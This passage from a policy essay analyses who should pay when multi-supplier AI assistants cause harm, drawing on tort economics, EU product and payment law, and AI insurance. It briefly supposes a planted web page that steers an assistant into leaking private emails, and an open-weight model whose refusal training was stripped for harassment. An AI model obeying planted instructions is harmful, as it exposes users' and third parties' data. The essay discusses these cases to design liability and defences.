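Search makes it harder to trace a false statement. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, sued Google because an AI-written answer above its search results falsely said the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. If the falsehood was already on a web page, the victim can pursue the page's author. If the model combined two true pages into a false statement, the company behind the answer is the obvious defendant. When different companies supply the search service and the model, the victim would need to see both the pages the search service returned and the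 answer the model wrote.

Courts elsewhere have been more willing to hold the operator responsible. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg issued an interim order against Elon Musk's company xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely claimed that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That reasoning would apply whichever supplier's model the airline had used.

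### What contracts can and cannot shift

A company that has compensated a victim may try to recover the money from the supplier whose part failed. EU law lets it pursue other liable companies under national rules, but contracts often change how much it can recover. A supplier may promise an indemnity, agreeing to reimburse its customer for certain claims, or it may cap what it owes.

Suppose a court orders a phone maker to pay an injured user €100,000 for a model's mistake, and the model supplier's contract caps its liability at €20,000. The user still receives the full amount, and the phone maker bears the other €80,000. The directive also lets a manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from a small company whose software it uses, which protects small toolmakers from a claim that could bankrupt them.

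Since 2023, large model suppliers have promised to indemnify business customers, mainly against copyright claims. These indemnities typically exclude claims that arise from combining the model with another company's product. If a company lets users mix models and tools, its supplier may not cover the resulting claims.

Under the directive, no contract can limit or exclude what a company owes the injured person. Apple's $250 cap would therefore not apply to a European claim for deleted family videos. Neither would the cap in OpenAI's consumer terms, which have long limited its liability to the past year's fees or $100, whichever is more. Such caps can still apply to losses the directive doesn't cover, such as a payment to the wrong person, if consumer law allows them.

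In the United States, terms of use generally bind the person who accepted them. They may cap what she can recover for financial losses or send her dispute to private arbitration, though courts often refuse to enforce waivers for serious injuries. Her sister never agreed to the terms, so they shouldn't limit her own claim.

When a user connects a model herself, the phone maker may have no contract with the model's supplier, and therefore no indemnity from it. A cautious phone maker would want a signed agreement before letting any model run inside its assistant. In the EU, that agreement would also be good evidence that the phone maker had consented to the connection, which would make it liable for the model's defects.

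## How responsibility could be divided among several suppliers

Where no contract settles who pays when a replacement model or tool fails, lawmakers could set a rule in advance. Their choice would also affect how many accidents happen, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. But if a platform owner expects to pay for accidents caused by rivals' products, it also has a reason to keep those products off its platform.

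### Who can prevent the harm and who can pay

Economists who study accident law look for the "cheapest cost avoider", a term from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for the person or company that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose the platform owner could prevent a certain mistake for €0.10 per user by making its confirmation screen clearer, while retraining the model would prevent it for €1. The platform owner should then bear the loss, even though the model made the mistake.

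This works only if the company can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when it can't. Let *x* be the amount a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *L* the loss. Society does best if the company minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*

A company whose assets *y* are smaller than its potential liability *L* can lose only *y*. It therefore chooses the spending on care, *x*, that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, and takes too little care. In Shavell's example, a company with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000.

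Suppose this company could spend $500 to cut the probability of the accident from 2% to 1%. That would prevent $1,000 of expected harm but save the company only $300, so it wouldn't spend the $500.

Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which excuses a company that has taken proper care. The company would then spend the $500, because it expects to pay $600 (2% of $30,000) if it is careless. For small suppliers, a clear standard of care may therefore prevent more accidents than strict liability. But victims of accidents that happen despite proper care receive no compensation.

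Companies with few assets also have little reason to insure. If the company in the example bought full cover, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never bear. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can shut out small companies that ought to be in business, and that insurance tends to weaken the incentive to take care if the insurer can't see how careful its customer is.

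Some wrongdoers never reach court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the "disappearing defendant" problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. A large company might also leave risky work to a nearly insolvent supplier. According to *Liability and organizational choice*, such a supplier takes the wrong amount of care, and the resulting accidents may cost the large company more than it saves.

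### Four rules and four accidents

Lawmakers could divide the losses from a swapped part in several ways:

- **Refund-and-recover:** the platform owner compensates the user at once, then claims the money back from the supplier at fault.
- **Liability by control:** each company pays for the part it controlled, and the user claims from each of them.
- **Certification with a cap:** a supplier that has passed a recognised test owes at most a fixed sum, which it must insure. The platform owner pays only for its own mistakes.
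- **User's risk:** anyone who replaces a part bears her own losses from it.

No rule suits every accident, because the company that could have prevented the harm isn't always the one that has the records or the money:

| Accident | Who could have prevented it | Who has the records | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri passes a question to another company's chatbot, which recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine | The chatbot's supplier | The supplier, unless its terms forbid it to keep them | The supplier, if it is large |
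| A replacement model misreads a request, and the phone's payment tool sends money to the wrong person | The model supplier, or the platform owner with a better confirmation screen | Both companies have part of them | The platform owner, but perhaps not the supplier |
| A planted web page makes the assistant send private emails to a stranger | The platform owner, the model supplier or the search company | All three have part of them | All three, if they are large, but the attacker has vanished |
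| A man installs an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, and uses it to harass a former partner | The man himself | The man, who can delete them, and the messaging company | Often nobody in full |

Liability by control works well for the medical advice because the chatbot's supplier can test it on thousands of medical questions and block dangerous answers, while the platform owner can't check a dose. The platform owner would be at fault only if it had caused the error, for instance by leaving out the user's kidney disease when it passed on her question. Refund-and-recover would help her less than it seems, because assessing an injury can take months. A cap would leave the most badly injured people with the largest unpaid losses. The user can't sensibly accept the risk either, since she asked because she didn't know the answer.

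Responsibility for the leaked emails is harder to assign. The search company could have ranked the page lower, and a better model might have ignored it. But the operating system can hold back private data whichever model is running, as in the modified Android that Zhao and colleagues built, so the platform owner is probably the cheapest cost avoider. Under liability by control, the user would have to prove this from three companies' records. Refund-and-recover would spare her that, but lawmakers would have to set a price for leaked emails. A cap would let suppliers predict what such attacks could cost them, which matters because no model resists all of them. The user's-risk rule is unfair here because the emails also contain the secrets of other people, who never accepted the risk.

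In the harassment case, suppose someone removed the model's training to refuse such requests before the man downloaded it. The original developer can't recall the file, and whoever altered it may be anonymous. If the platform owner had to pay first, its safest response would be to block every model that people run at home. The man should be responsible. The user's-risk rule covers only his own losses, so his former partner must still be able to sue him.

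Certification can't cover a model that anyone may alter after the test, but it could cover one exact version if the phone checked the file's digital fingerprint before running it. That would help people who want a tested model at home, but it wouldn't stop the man from using an altered one on another computer.

### A €100,000 payment to the wrong person

For the misread request, suppose a user asks her assistant to pay the €100,000 deposit on a flat to her notary. The replacement model picks another contact with a similar name. The platform owner's payment tool displays the amount but not the recipient, and she approves. A court later assigns 80% of the fault to the model supplier and 20% to the platform owner, but the supplier is insolvent and has nothing left. The table assumes that certified suppliers owe at most €50,000 and must insure that amount:

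| Rule | Platform owner pays | Supplier's insurer pays | User loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund-and-recover | €100,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Liability by control | €20,000 | €0 | €80,000 |
| Certification with a cap | €20,000 | €50,000 | €30,000 |
| User's risk | €0 | €0 | €100,000 |

If the supplier could pay, the platform owner would recover €80,000 from it under refund-and-recover. Under liability by control, the user would get all her money back, though from two companies. But under certification with a cap, she would still lose €30,000. Lawmakers could make the insurance compulsory without granting the cap, since of the two only the insurance protects her.

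### Whether the platform owner opens, vets or refuses

Suppose one user in 100,000 suffers such a loss each year, which makes the expected loss €1 per user. Testing models before admitting them costs 30 cents per user and halves the number of losses. It is therefore worth doing, because it prevents 50 cents of harm. If the supplier can't pay, the platform owner faces these yearly costs per user:

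| Rule | Without testing | With testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund-and-recover | €1.00 | €0.80 | Test |
| Liability by control | €0.20 | €0.40 | Don't test |
| User's risk | €0 | €0.30 | Don't test |

Under certification, the supplier would pay for the test, and the platform owner's cost would fall to 10 cents. The owner would then have little financial reason to refuse a certified model or to test it again.

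Under refund-and-recover, if the supplier can pay its 80%, the platform owner no longer gains from testing because its own share is only 20 cents per user. The supplier expects to pay the other 80 cents, so it has a reason to test, since testing would cost it 30 cents and save it 40. Under liability by control, a solvent supplier has the same reason to test, but if the supplier is insolvent, nobody has enough reason to. Refund-and-recover also encourages the platform owner to ask whether a supplier is insured.

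The disadvantage is that a platform owner free to refuse a model would admit it only if doing so earned the owner more than 80 cents per user. The owner would be even less willing if the model took customers from its own assistant. Refund-and-recover without a duty to open the phone to other suppliers' models would therefore probably lead to a single supplier.

### When the law forces the platform owner to admit a rival

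A platform owner can fairly object to paying for harm caused by a rival that it had to let in. It didn't choose the rival, and it may not be able to charge for the risk or insist on a contract. The opposing view is that a company will look for bad assistants only if it has to pay for the harm they cause.

The figures above support the second view, but only if the platform owner may test the rival product and reject it if it fails. If the law forbids that, liability can't improve the vetting, and the platform owner ends up subsidising careless competitors. Liability can still improve the parts the platform owner controls, such as the confirmation screen.

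A platform owner that has to pay for accidents can also become too strict, because it loses money when it admits a dangerous assistant but not when it rejects a safe one. Google, which writes the certification terms for Android, already has a commercial reason to reject Gemini's competitors, and having to pay for accidents would give it another.

A better arrangement would make whoever approves an assistant, whether Google or an outside certifier, liable for careless approvals. To keep the approver from refusing everyone, it would have to decide by a deadline, and rejected suppliers could appeal to an independent body. Either way, the platform owner would remain liable for its own screens and permissions.

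### What happened when banks had to open up

The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a 2015 EU law, already lets bank customers use an outside company, called a payment initiation service, to send payment orders to their bank. The bank may not require a contract with that company beforehand, and it has to pay first when something goes wrong.

Suppose €500 leaves her account this way and she says she never approved it. The bank generally has to refund her by the end of the next business day. The outside company must prove that its part of the transaction worked properly, and it must compensate the bank if it was at fault. PSD2's article on *Liability in the case of payment initiation services* also requires the bank to refund payments that failed or went through incorrectly.

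Refunding the customer is simpler than deciding which company should bear the loss. Zhang's *PSD2 allocation of liabilities* notes that, before September 2019, the British version of these rules set no deadline for the outside company to answer the bank and no procedure for disagreements. The regulator allowed voluntary agreements on how to settle such claims, but Zhang saw little reason for an outside company to sign one, since it would mainly make it easier for banks to claim money from it. Each company was also responsible only for its own "sphere of influence", which the regulator defined as the parts it controls. This definition is circular when the dispute is about who controlled what. Dividing liability by control would cause the same disputes among an assistant's suppliers.

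Finextra's *Trust in open banking* likewise found that the industry had no common framework for these claims. Open Banking's *Dispute Management* describes Britain's later, partial solution, a system that banks and outside companies use to exchange information and request repayment after a bank has refunded a customer.

It did not end the complaints. At an industry meeting recorded in Open Banking's *Payments Sprint Discussion Session* (2022), a new bank that also offered payment initiation named "asymmetry of liability" as the key barrier. A later government review still called for "clarity on liability", Open Banking Expo reported. It pointed to Brazil, where a body formed by industry associations can manage all disputes between participating companies. These are mostly complaints and proposals, which don't show how often banks recover their money.

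In open banking, a public authority decides which outside companies may operate, a safeguard that assistants lack. These companies need less starting capital than other payment companies and can rely on professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims over mistakes in their work. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2022) considered these requirements proportionate and found no evidence to justify lighter ones.

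Banks can't repeat that vetting each time a customer uses an outside company. Under the current rules, the EBA considers it an illegal obstacle for a bank to check whether its customer really consented to an outside service, according to JD Supra's *When is an obstacle not an obstacle*. Banks therefore have to refund payments they had limited power to prevent.

The largest gap is in what banks must refund. Fraudulent bank transfers cost €2.2 billion in 2024, and customers bore about 85% of that, according to the ECB and EBA's *Joint report on payment fraud* (2025). Most of their losses came from scams in which they made the payment themselves. A user whose assistant follows a planted instruction could also have to bear the loss, because she gave the assistant permission to pay.

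### What the new payment rules change

A new Payment Services Regulation keeps refund-and-recover. Under the compromise text (Council of the EU, 2026), the outside company, if liable, must compensate the bank "immediately", and it still has to prove that its own part worked. The text also makes the ban on checking the customer's consent explicit.

The bank can also recover money from a website host that knowingly leaves illegal content online, if that content leads to certain kinds of fraud. A similar rule for assistants could make the host of a planted page liable, but only after somebody had reported the page.

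Banks will also have to refund consumers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank, unless the consumer was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. Someone who pays a fraudster posing as a relative or a police officer gets no such refund, as The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) explains. The European Banking Federation (2024) had opposed a "one-sided refund obligation", arguing that telecoms companies and online platforms could prevent much of this fraud. The new text requires those companies to help prevent fraud, but banks must still pay the refund first.

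If an assistant sends money to the wrong account, who bears the loss would depend largely on who supplied the account number. A bank doesn't have to refund a customer who gave it the wrong number, but if a payment initiation service supplied it, the bank must refund her and can claim the money from the service. A customer whose assistant pays through a licensed service might therefore be fully protected. If the assistant instead fills in the form in her bank's own app, its entry would probably count as her own, and the same mistake by the same model could cost her €100,000.

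The regulation also lets customers set spending limits and delays any increase made remotely by four hours, unless the customer has changed or switched off the delay. This precaution would suit assistants, because a hijacked assistant with a €500 limit could do little damage before the user noticed.

The Council approved the text on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A European Parliament committee followed on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief expects the final vote on 14 December. The regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, so it probably won't apply before autumn 2028. It will also require phone makers to give payment apps fair access to hardware such as the contactless chip.

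### Records that show which part failed

Recovering money from a supplier requires evidence of what each part did. In the €100,000 example, the model's output shows that it chose the wrong contact, and a record of the confirmation screen shows that the recipient's name was missing. Without that record, the platform owner could deny responsibility for its 20% share.

A usable log would give each request a number that every company passes on to the next. Each company would record the time, its software version, what it received and what it returned. The operating system would add the exact text of any confirmation screen and the user's response. Web companies already use a standard called Trace Context to follow requests across several firms' software in this way. The version number would identify the model, but rerunning that model after an accident would be weak evidence of what it did, because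 the same model can respond differently to the same request.

The full log, including private emails, could stay encrypted on the user's phone, while each company kept only a hash of its part. A hash is a short code computed from a text that changes if even one character of the text does. After an accident, the user would hand over the relevant part of the log, and the hashes would prove that nobody had edited it. Eighteen months would be a reasonable minimum for keeping the records, because the payment regulation gives customers up to that long to report a faulty transaction.

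This works less well when the user is the wrongdoer. The man who harassed his former partner could delete everything on his own computer, leaving only the messaging company's records.

### Insurance for AI harm

Insurers sell some cover for AI, mostly to businesses. The German company Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy for companies whose AI tools make costly mistakes. It pays if a tool performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. For example, it might cover a chatbot whose accuracy had fallen from 95% to 85%, but not the mistakes the chatbot was already making at 95%. If a model picks the wrong notary but its overall performance hasn't declined, the policy might not cover the mistake.

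The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched the same year, tests AI agents against its own standard before it insures them. This addresses Shavell's concern about insurers that can't observe how careful their customers are.

Other insurers are limiting their exposure. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. They worry most about one fault causing many losses at once. A single €100,000 mistake is easy to insure, but if a faulty model update caused the same mistake on 10,000 phones, the losses would reach €1 billion.

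A small model supplier may therefore struggle to buy the insurance that a certification scheme requires, and the scheme would then exclude it no matter how safe its model was. Lawmakers could instead create a shared fund, like the ones that compensate victims of uninsured and unidentified drivers in EU countries. With the risk assumed above, a fund that covered an insolvent supplier's 80% share would cost 80 cents per user per year. The platform owner could refund the user immediately and recover the supplier's share from the fund. To keep suppliers careful, the fund would have to charge more to those whose models caused more accidents, which would be possible only if the logs identified the model behind each accident and its supplier.
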